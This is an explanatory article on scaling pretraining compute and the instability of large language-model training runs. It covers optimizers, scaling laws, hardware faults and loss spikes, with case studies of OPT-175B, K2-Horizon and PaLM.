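# Scaling pretraining compute and the instability of very large training runs

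## Pretraining, scaling laws and the ways a run can fail

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making a large language model. The model's parameters start as random numbers, and it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Later stages, which teach it to follow instructions or reason at length, start from the pretrained model. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Since about 2020, developers have improved their models in large part by using more computation for pretraining.

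Developers monitor a training run by its loss, the average penalty for mispredicting the next token, which should fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In large runs, the loss sometimes jumps, climbs without coming back down, or falls smoothly but ends higher than it should have. Developers have traced some of these failures to a cause and worked around others without finding one.

### One training step

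Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Raw scores called attention logits determine how much each token draws on each of the others. Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained their models for 250,000 steps by default.

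A step starts with a batch of text. Kaplan and colleagues used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each, about half a million tokens in all. At every position the model turns the preceding text into output logits z, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss depends only on the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is −ln p, averaged over the batch and measured in nats. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 250,000 would have an average loss of 12.4. Some developers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same number as the loss.

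Next comes the gradient: for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The chips compute it by working backwards through the layers, which costs about twice as much as the prediction did. An optimizer then uses the gradient to move the parameters. The standard one is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined as follows for a parameter θ with gradient g at step t:

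m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − α · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of its square. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero (m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t), and likewise for v). α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so that m reflects roughly the last ten steps and v the last thousand.

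The most important part of the update is the division of m̂ by √v̂. If a parameter's gradient has pointed the same way for a while, m̂ and √v̂ are about equal in size and the parameter moves by about α, whether the gradients are large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ is close to zero and the parameter hardly moves. Kingma and Ba therefore describe α as an approximate bound on the step, though with their default settings a parameter whose gradient has been zero until now can move by about three times α. The bound also depends on v being up to date, and some explanations of loss spikes begin with v being out of date.

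Every so often the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and Adam's running averages. If something goes wrong, the developers can do a rollback, which means loading an earlier checkpoint and continuing from there. They lose the steps taken after that checkpoint.

### Clipping, warmup, experts and rounding

Developers add safeguards to this loop. One is gradient clipping, which Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proposed in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* for an older type of network whose gradients tended to explode. If the length ‖g‖ of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold, the system replaces g with threshold × g / ‖g‖, which reduces its length to the threshold and keeps its direction. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, use a threshold of 1, a common choice, with AdamW, a variant of Adam that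 also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Adam already cancels out the general scale of the gradients, so clipping helps mainly by keeping a single unusually large gradient from entering the running averages at full size.

Warmup, another safeguard, raises the learning rate from near zero to its full value over the start of training. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps and then lowered the rate gradually to zero. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) relates warmup to sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss surface curves around the current parameters. Sharpness limits how high the learning rate can go before training becomes unstable. When the rate rises slowly, it crosses that limit later and more gradually, and sharpness can fall before the rate reaches its full value.

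A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture of experts (MoE), the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 192 experts in most of its layers. Each token goes to eight of them and to one more that all tokens share. The model has about 379 billion parameters, of which about 23.6 billion are active for any one token. The router is trained along with the rest of the model, so it is one more part that can go wrong during a run.

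Rounding can also contribute to instability. Computers store a number in a fixed number of bits, with some for the exponent, which sets the range, and some for the fraction, which sets how close together two distinct values can be. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster and saves memory.

| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
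| FP32 | 8 and 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |

FP16 is more precise than BF16, but it overflows easily and rounds very small gradients to zero. BF16 has the range of FP32 but less precision. The gaps between representable values also widen as numbers grow, so in BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A parameter near 0.5 cannot register an update of 0.0001, because the nearest BF16 values are much further away. Most developers therefore use mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic in a small format and applying updates to a more precise copy of the parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla used such a copy, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists among its differences from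 its predecessor, Gopher.

### Compute and the scaling law

The cost of a run follows from the step. Prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Kaplan and colleagues therefore estimated training compute as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, not counting those that translate tokens into the model's internal vectors, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out a part of attention that grows with the length of the text, but not much depends on it: when Hoffmann and colleagues counted operations in detail for six models, they came within about 10% of 6ND each time. In an MoE only the active parameters count. The largest K2-Horizon model saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, so its run took about 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model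 of the same total size would have needed sixteen times as much.

Kaplan and colleagues trained many small models and found that the loss fell along a straight line when they plotted it against compute with both axes logarithmic. Such a line is a power law. For compute spent in the best way they could find, it reads

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

with C₀ a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 2.00 would become 1.78. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million. This is the estimate of 2020, and it treats the whole loss as reducible. That cannot hold forever, as Kaplan and colleagues themselves pointed out, since text is never perfectly predictable.

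Hoffmann and colleagues put in a floor. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

in which E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, the second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having trained on finite text. Their main finding was about the balance between the two penalties. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most new compute into larger models; Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a large range of tests.

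The constants took longer to settle. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 245 of the data points from a published plot and found that the reported fit did not match them, because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and the published values were rounded. Their own fit gives E as 1.82 (against 1.69), α as 0.348 and β as 0.366. If N and D grow in balance, ten times the compute then removes about 34% of the reducible part of the loss. That is far more than 11%, but it is a percentage of a much smaller quantity. For a model like Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a total loss of about 1.97 nats, only 0.16 of it above the floor, E. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.92. Nobody has measured the floor directly. OpenAI uses the loss on held-out text as its main gauge of pretraining progress and has published figures for its own models,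 but it lists the unknown floor among the gauge's weaknesses.

Even so, scaling laws were valuable because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, developers can usually afford to train a large model only once. A scaling law let them fit a curve to cheap runs and estimate the loss of an expensive one in advance. Kaplan and colleagues saw trends that held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Someone deciding whether to build a larger cluster now had a forecast of the return, which was rare in machine learning. The forecast covered loss rather than what the model would be able to do, but lower loss had so far brought better models, so adding compute became a strategy in its own right.

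Such a law describes runs that succeed. It is fitted to the final losses of small models with sensible settings, and neither formula has a term for instability. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute, and wrote that the reason was unclear. Those five models were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, so the formula may not hold at such extremes, and the original fit was still poor when they were included. Excluding them is defensible as curve-fitting. But a developer who extrapolates from the remaining 240 points can estimate only the loss a healthy large run should reach, not the odds that the run will be healthy.

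### Four kinds of failure

A run can suffer a hardware fault, a transient spike, a divergence or a quiet shortfall. Hardware faults are the most common and have little to do with learning. Typically a chip, a memory module or a cable breaks, the job stops, and the developer sees an error. Because the chips exchange gradients at every step, one broken part can halt all of them. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. Larger clusters are interrupted more often because they have more parts that can break. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs lasted five years on average, the first failure would still come within half an hour.

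Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that hardware caused 78% of interruptions in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, most often because of faults in the GPUs' memory. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, so training would proceed only 44% of the time. To reduce the lost time, they divide the cluster into replicas and restart only the one with the broken part, which raises the figure to 80%. An ordinary fault of this kind wastes time and money but leaves the model unharmed, and the loss resumes from the last checkpoint.

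Some hardware faults are worse because they do not stop the job. In silent data corruption, a defective chip returns a wrong number with no error message, and the run continues with it. Salpekar and colleagues count 37 interruptions from such numerical faults. They traced all of them to seven machines, after investigations that took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two during the training of its Gemini models.

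In a transient spike, the loss jumps within a few steps and then comes back down by itself. This can happen even when all the hardware is working. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a predecessor of K2-Horizon, flags a spike when the loss is more than five standard deviations from its usual level. Most spikes in that run occurred in the first 40% of training. The developers left narrow spikes alone and rolled back only for wide ones.

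Divergence is a rise in loss from which the run does not recover without intervention. It can begin exactly like a spike, so a developer watching the loss climb has to decide whether to wait or roll back before knowing which it is. It can also begin slowly and late. Chen and colleagues trained two models of 404 million parameters at different learning rates, on roughly twelve times as much text as the Chinchilla rule prescribes. The two loss curves were nearly identical for most of training. Then the model with the higher rate stopped improving, and its loss rose steadily. Chen and colleagues call this a time-bomb spike. In a frontier-scale run, most of the budget would be spent before anything looked wrong.

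In a quiet shortfall, the loss falls smoothly along a curve of the right shape but ends higher than predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues produced small shortfalls on purpose by planning the learning rate's decline for a longer run than the one they carried out. When the planned run was more than 25% longer, the final loss was clearly worse. A developer can notice this kind of failure only with a good forecast, and the forecast itself may be wrong, as the history of the Chinchilla constants suggests.

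Even a small increase in final loss can offset a large amount of compute. Under the corrected formula, a Chinchilla-sized run whose final loss was 0.02 nats (1%) too high would be no better than a healthy run with half the compute. Such a shortfall is arguably the most worrying kind of failure, because a developer can release the model without ever learning that anything was wrong.

These categories describe what a developer sees, and one cause can appear in several of them. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced hardware corruption under controlled conditions and observed both short-lived spikes and lasting parameter drift. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the damage can stay hidden while lowering the quality of the finished model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that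 on defective machines from a production fleet, the loss stayed close to normal while the parameters moved away from those obtained on a healthy machine, so a normal loss curve does not rule out corruption.

### What "unexplained" can mean

When developers call a failure unexplained, they may mean that they don't know what triggered it at that particular step. In the loss curves in *COPUS* (2026), some spikes are clearly triggered by increases in batch size, but others occur during steady training, and the paper names no trigger for them. Causes can also be unclear on the hardware side. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), more than 10% of incidents in three months of the company's training jobs were hangs, slowdowns or odd loss curves whose root causes were often elusive.

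Knowing what triggers a spike does not explain how the trigger causes it. *COPUS* gives a mechanism for the spikes that follow an increase in batch size. The learning rate rises with the batch size, but Adam's average of squared gradients still reflects the old scale, so the updates are too large for a few steps. Often there is no such explanation, or there are several competing ones. Chen and colleagues found in small models that skipping the batches that set off spikes only postponed the next ones, and they infer that the state of the model or the optimizer was partly responsible. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes competing laws for how the randomness of batches can push a model out of a region of low loss. In one, the chance of escape depends exponentially on the height of the barrier; in another, it follows a power law; and in a third, rare large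 jumps dominate. According to the paper, nobody has measured which law holds in language-model pretraining.

Finally, a fix may work although nobody has a satisfactory theory of why. Warmup is the clearest example. Kaplan and colleagues used it routinely in 2020, but Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, still described its theoretical foundations as poorly understood. They offered an explanation based on how the curvature of the loss surface shrinks as the loss falls. The lack of a settled theory hardly matters for the current run, since the fix works, but it leaves a developer with no principled way to predict at what size the fix will stop working. The developer has to find out by training the larger model.

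## OPT-175B and K2-Horizon: two runs with public records

Developers rarely publish a record of what happened during a large training run. Meta published one for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that it trained in the winter of 2021–22. The Institute of Foundation Models published one for its K2-Horizon models in 2026. The largest K2-Horizon model took almost seven times as much compute as OPT-175B, and its developers had automated much of what Meta's engineers did by hand. Still, when the loss diverged, both teams loaded an earlier checkpoint and tried again.

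### How Meta trained OPT-175B

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that they aimed to build a model of about the size and performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 that outside researchers could study. They released the engineers' logbook along with the code. According to *opt 175b*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, the logbook is 114 pages long and the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022.

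The run used 992 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues scheduled the learning rate to decline over 300 billion tokens, so the training compute was about 3.2 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND estimate. To reduce the risk of instability, they copied most of GPT-3's settings. They also left out some parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because these seemed to make spikes in the gradient norm (the length of the whole gradient) more likely in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

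The peak learning rate for OPT-175B looks odd next to those of the smaller OPT models. Their rates fall as the models grow, from 6 × 10⁻⁴ at 125 million parameters to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ at 66 billion. At 175 billion, the rate goes back up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. A higher rate generally makes instability more likely, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention this in their account of the divergences.

According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of teaching notes that uses OPT-175B as an example, the team wasted some early tuning runs because of a bug in the code that splits each layer across several chips. The team then found major problems through live monitoring during its first full-scale attempt.

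### Machine failures, from OPT-175B to Llama 3

During the main run, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. For each one, engineers paused training, tested the machines, took the faulty ones out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 hosts, or servers, in a run that needed 124 at a time, at the usual eight GPUs per host. Because there were far more replaced hosts than manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system also restarted itself at least 70 times. The failures may have come in bursts, since a 2024 survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, cites over 40 interruptions in one two-week period.

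According to the survey, Llama 3 405B, Meta's larger model of 2024, had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, and hardware caused 78% of the failures. That total includes the 419 unexpected interruptions mentioned earlier, which average almost eight a day, compared with fewer than two hardware restarts a day for OPT-175B. But the Llama 3 cluster had more than sixteen times as many GPUs and was more reliable per GPU. It had about one unexpected interruption for every 2,100 GPU-days (one GPU running for one day), whereas OPT-175B had a hardware restart roughly every 600. At OPT-175B's rate per GPU, the Llama 3 run would have stopped more than once an hour.

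Keeping a training job running has become a separate skill. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, sets aside about half an hour for starting a run and an hour for keeping it going. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) lists three reasons to restart a job: an error, a hang, and an anomaly in the training metrics, such as a loss spike. Existing software could not recover from any of these automatically, so developers often took turns on call.

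Engineers respond to all three cases by reloading the last checkpoint, but this works less well after a divergence than after an ordinary hardware fault. The checkpoint may already contain whatever went wrong, so the run can fail again in the same way. The engineers then have to decide how far back to go and whether to change anything before they resume.

### Steering OPT-175B through its divergences

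Meta's engineers based that decision partly on the loss-scaling factor, which was designed for another purpose. They kept the model's parameters in FP16, a format that rounds very small gradients to zero, and loss scaling is the standard remedy. The system multiplies the loss by a factor before it computes the gradients, which enlarges them all equally, then divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. If a gradient overflows, the system skips the update and lowers the factor. After enough steps without an overflow, it raises the factor again. A factor that keeps falling therefore means that gradients are overflowing at ever lower scales.

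Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor crashed to zero and the activations of the final layer (the numbers it outputs) grew sharply. They describe this as a correlation and do not say which came first. They used it to choose restart points, looking for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. They then lowered the learning rate and resumed training.

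This usually let the run continue, but the learning rate no longer followed the planned schedule, which was a warmup of 2,000 steps and then a steady decline to 10% of the peak. The engineers changed the learning rate several times during the run, and each change visibly affected the model's perplexity on held-out text.

Early in training, they also lowered the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its current gradient and keeps no running averages, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss-scaling factor by hand helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. They also moved to a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's library for training models across many chips, and found that it reduced the pressure on the activations and sped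 up training.

The team made all these changes during one run, with no comparison run, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. The Megatron upgrade is especially hard to interpret, because if new software alone made the activations more stable, some of the instability may have come from the code rather than from how the model was learning.

A proposed explanation came about fifteen months after the run ended, too late to help the engineers choose their remedies. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), five of whom had also worked on OPT, call such divergences "previously unexplained" and attribute them to the Adam optimizer. In their theory, Adam can enter a state in which its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that would lower the loss. That would fit the failed switch to plain gradient descent,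 since Adam would have caused the divergences but was also the only one of the two optimizers that learned fast enough.

OPT-175B still turned out roughly as planned. It matched GPT-3 on ten of sixteen standard language tests and did worse on three. Nobody knows whether a smoother run would have produced a better model.

### How the K2-Horizon developers watched the loss

The largest K2-Horizon model, which its developers call the flagship, trained for 450,000 steps on about 34 million tokens each. This took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, as calculated earlier. The developers began a second phase after 210,000 steps, when they changed the mix of text, discarded Adam's running averages and raised the learning rate from near zero again over 1,000 steps. Apart from the warmup at the start of each phase, they kept the learning rate at its peak of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. They did the matrix arithmetic in BF16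 and kept an FP32 copy of the parameters. BF16 seldom needs loss scaling because of its wide range, so a run like this lacks the loss-scale readings that Meta's engineers used to monitor OPT-175B.

*K2-Horizon* describes a program that checked the last 35 minutes of losses every half hour. If it found ten consecutive steps with every loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. The system saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so there was normally one close by. A looser test alerted the engineers without restarting the run.

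The thresholds are fixed numbers, so they suit only one range of losses. In the last 2,000 steps of phase 1, the loss averaged 0.88. In phase 2, which used different text, it started at 1.10 and ended at 0.98, so ordinary steps were above the first threshold. The developers acknowledge that someone has to retune the thresholds when the loss level shifts.

The monitor also tracked only the training loss, which does not reflect every problem. The developers tested the 3.7-billion-parameter model at intervals during mid-training, a stage after pretraining that uses longer and more carefully chosen texts. At one checkpoint, its score had dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 points on a set of school mathematics problems, but the loss had not spiked. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint, and the developers offer no explanation.

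To count spikes, they used a more careful detector, which they had introduced for K2-V2. It measures how unusual each loss is compared with the recent past:

z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 × MAD_t)

Here y_t is the loss at step t, and m_t is the median loss over a window covering the most recent 1% of the run's full length. MAD_t is the median distance between the losses in that window and their running medians. The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the noise follows a bell curve. Because the formula uses medians, a few extreme values barely shift the baseline. An average and standard deviation would rise with every spike and make the next one harder to detect.

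A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one phase 1 episode, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and z was about 15. One unit of z was about 0.012 nats, so a rise of about 0.06 nats would have counted as a spike. Half of the phase 1 episodes lasted four steps or fewer, too short for the live monitor's ten-step test. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17 and the largest at about 950.

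### What happened across the six models

The developers applied the detector to all six models in the family. They counted episodes on the path to the final model separately from those on branches they later discarded. They also distinguished a restart, which resumes from the latest checkpoint, from a rollback, which resumes from an earlier one. The compute figures below are calculated from 6ND; the other figures are the developers' counts.

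| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 2.7 × 10²² | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 9.1 × 10²³ | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B (MoE) | 6.1 × 10²³ | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
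| Flagship, phase 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| Flagship, phase 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

Neither compute nor model size alone explains the number of rollbacks. The 32B model is dense, so it took about twice as much compute as the flagship, but the developers rolled it back a third as often. The 7B model took less than a quarter of the 32B model's compute but needed more than three times as many rollbacks. The flagship has by far the most total parameters, and its first phase was by far the least stable per step, but the 7B model had the most rollbacks in total, 43 against the flagship's 40.

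The batches alone cannot have determined when these models spiked. The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches at every step, as did the 3.7B and 36B models. The 3.7B and 36B models also had the same peak learning rate, yet one had 226 spike episodes and the other 33. Their different architectures complicate this comparison, as does the detector, which measures each model against its own usual noise.

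The number of spikes is also a poor measure of how much trouble a run is in. The 3.7B model had 225 spike episodes on its final path, but the developers rolled it back only once, so most of the spikes evidently subsided without intervention.

In other respects these runs were very predictable. The four models from 3.7B to 36B trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. When the developers divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted it against progress through the run, the four curves nearly coincided. Dividing by the final value guarantees agreement only at the end of the run. A developer could use one of these models to predict the general course of another's loss, but would learn little about how many times the other run would need rescuing.

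The developers introduced one safeguard against instability, called grouped RMSNorm. Transformers repeatedly rescale the list of numbers that represents each token so that a typical entry has a size of about 1. A single entry can still reach the square root of the list's length, which is about 78 in the flagship. Grouped RMSNorm lowers that limit by splitting the list and rescaling each part separately. The developers say this substantially improved stability. They describe two models as unstable, the flagship and the 7B model. The flagship did not use grouped RMSNorm, which fits their claim, but the 7B model did, with a limit of 32.

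### When the spikes occurred

*K2-V2* reports that most spikes occurred in the first 40% of the run. Its model is dense, has 70 billion parameters, and was trained on 12.25 trillion tokens. Training took about 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as the K2-Horizon flagship. If spikes came at a steady rate, 40% of them would fall in the first 40% of a run. In the K2-Horizon runs with a constant learning rate, the share was between 43% and 67%, so the spikes were only somewhat concentrated at the start and continued late into training.

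The developers suspect the learning rate is the cause. In K2-V2 it declined along a cosine curve, slowly at the start and end and faster in between. Most K2-Horizon runs kept the learning rate at its peak until the end of pretraining. The developers then averaged the last few checkpoints, which has a similar effect to lowering the rate, and lowered the rate itself during mid-training. The one exception was the 0.9B model, which followed a cosine curve and had 91% of its episodes in the first 40% of the run.

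This is suggestive but not a controlled comparison, because the 0.9B model also had a smaller vocabulary and less than a quarter of the training text of the next larger model. K2-V2 and the 32B model are a better comparison, since both are dense and peaked at a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Only 52% of the 32B model's episodes came early. These two models still differ in size, batch size and data, so testing the explanation would require training the same model under both schedules.

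Lowering the learning rate also has drawbacks. The K2-V2 developers had planned to let it fall to zero because that had worked better in small trials. During the main run, however, the loss and the size of the parameters stopped changing much once the rate was below 1% of its peak, so the developers changed the schedule and held the rate at 1% of the peak. Meta's engineers had also changed their schedule mid-run, but they did so to stop divergences.

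At the start of mid-training, the flagship's learning rate returned to its peak, then fell to a tenth of that and stayed there. Over 57,000 steps, the run had 30 restarts, three rollbacks and twelve spike episodes, and most of the spikes were barely above the threshold. The developers call this far milder than pretraining. The rollbacks were shallower, at most 1,249 steps, but they were about as frequent per step as in phase 2 of pretraining. Two of the three came in the stage that began at the peak learning rate.

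It is also unclear why the flagship became more stable after phase 1, when rollbacks fell from 13.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 steps. The cause could be the new text or the fresh optimizer, which were both introduced at the phase change, or the model's longer training by that point.

### Did the gradient norm give a warning?

An early warning would let developers act before a spike does damage. The gradient norm is the natural candidate because the system already calculates it at every step. The K2-Horizon developers estimated how the chance of a spike beginning depended on the norm over the preceding steps, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted.

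The norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. When its logarithm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Values from 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. The developers do not treat the signal as an independent warning, because the rise comes so late that it may already be part of the spike.

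The signal would be a poor warning of spikes even if it nearly doubled the odds of one. Spikes began at roughly one step in a thousand in phase 1, so about 998 of every thousand flagged steps would still be ordinary. Gradient clipping rarely took effect, since the gradient norm exceeded the threshold of 1.0 at about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2.

### Stuck at step 199,500

The hardest stretch that the developers describe in the flagship's run came near the end of phase 1. Around step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Of the ten attempts to resume, six reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked within the next few steps. In one attempt, the loss was above 9 at step 199,540, and the run stopped three steps later.

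The run passed step 199,538 without a spike only after it rolled back to step 196,000 and repeated the same 3,500 steps of training. Four later attempts that resumed at step 199,500 also passed it. The loss then spiked near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the last of these spikes.

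The monitor had no rule against repeatedly reloading the same checkpoint. The developers left this out on purpose, because an engineer who sees repeated failures at one step can infer that the checkpoint is suspect. Software had taken over detection and routine restarts, but an engineer still had to judge how far to go back, as at Meta.

The longer replay did not spike, which suggests that the problem lay at least partly in the state saved in the checkpoint. If a bad batch had been enough to cause the spike, the replay should have spiked too, provided that it used the same text in the same order. The developers do not mention skipping any text, as Google's engineers had done for PaLM, or lowering the learning rate. They also do not identify what was wrong with the checkpoint at step 199,500, so the reason the second pass went better remains unknown.

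In an earlier episode, which ended more quickly, the loss began to climb at step 84,114, rising from about 0.9 to 5.4, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The developers let this branch run to step 84,547, then restarted from step 82,001. In the new branch, the loss did not spike over the same steps. The restart discarded the 433 steps after the trouble began and about 2,100 steps before it in which the loss had looked normal.

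### How much training the developers discarded

Neither record gives the total compute lost to failures. For OPT-175B, *opt 175b* uses a figure of 4.30 × 10²³ operations, which is higher than 6ND gives, perhaps because the chips recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. At the top speed Meta reported, this would have taken about 33 days without a break. The run took 63 calendar days, or 56 according to Susan Zhang, its lead author, so the page estimates uptime at between 52% and 59%. The lost weeks could include stops for broken hardware, slower running, and training that the engineers discarded after a divergence, but the estimate cannot separate these. Zhang and colleagues count the restarts due to hardware but not those due to divergences.

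The K2-Horizon developers sorted interruptions by how far the run went back, whatever the cause, and did not report a separate count of hardware faults. Of the flagship's 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike episode. Each rollback discarded more than 250 steps, and the deepest in each phase discarded 4,217 and 3,761 steps. Together, the rollbacks must have discarded at least 17,000 steps, or nearly 4% of the run, which used about a quarter as much compute as the whole of OPT-175B's training. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because most rollbacks were presumably deeper than the minimum and the estimate excludes restarts, including around fifty at the two worst checkpoints alone. On the 7B model, a single rollback discarded 22,124 steps. At about 20 million tokens a step, that is some 440 billion tokens, more than were planned for OPT-175B's entire run.

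Discarding branches also makes the final loss curve look calmer than the training was. Of the flagship's 376 spike episodes, 222 happened on discarded branches, so the final curve omits them. Some of these are the same spike recurring after each restart, so the count overstates the number of separate problems. For most large models, the only evidence outsiders have is whatever loss curve the developer publishes.

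## PaLM: loss spikes that the same data did not reproduce

PaLM is a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google described in 2022. Its loss spiked repeatedly during pretraining, and Google's engineers got past the spikes by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the data around each spike. When they trained on some of the skipped data from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike.

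### Twenty or more spikes

Later papers disagree on the number of loss spikes, although they all cite *PaLM* (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022). *COPUS* reports roughly 20, *ZClip* (2025), a paper on gradient clipping, reports more than 20, and Molybog and colleagues report dozens. The engineers reportedly restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike began and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, enough to cover the data just before and during the spike. The spike then did not recur. Twenty such restarts would have discarded about 2,000 steps, plus those the run took after each spike began and before the engineers stopped it, and would have skipped 4,000 to 10,000 batches.

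The accounts of the replay also differ slightly. Molybog and colleagues write that the skipped data caused no spike when the engineers fed it to the model again after the recovery. Chen and colleagues describe the test as replaying the same batches from different checkpoints. *ZClip* claims only that replaying a batch did not consistently reproduce the spike, which suggests that it sometimes did.

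### What the replay test rules out

If a batch were bad enough to cause a spike in any model, the loss would have spiked in the replay as well. The test therefore rules out bad data alone as the cause, at least for the batches that Google replayed. The data may still contribute, and Molybog and colleagues interpret the result this way: a batch may be harmful only to a model in a particular state, meaning its parameters and its optimizer's running averages at that moment.

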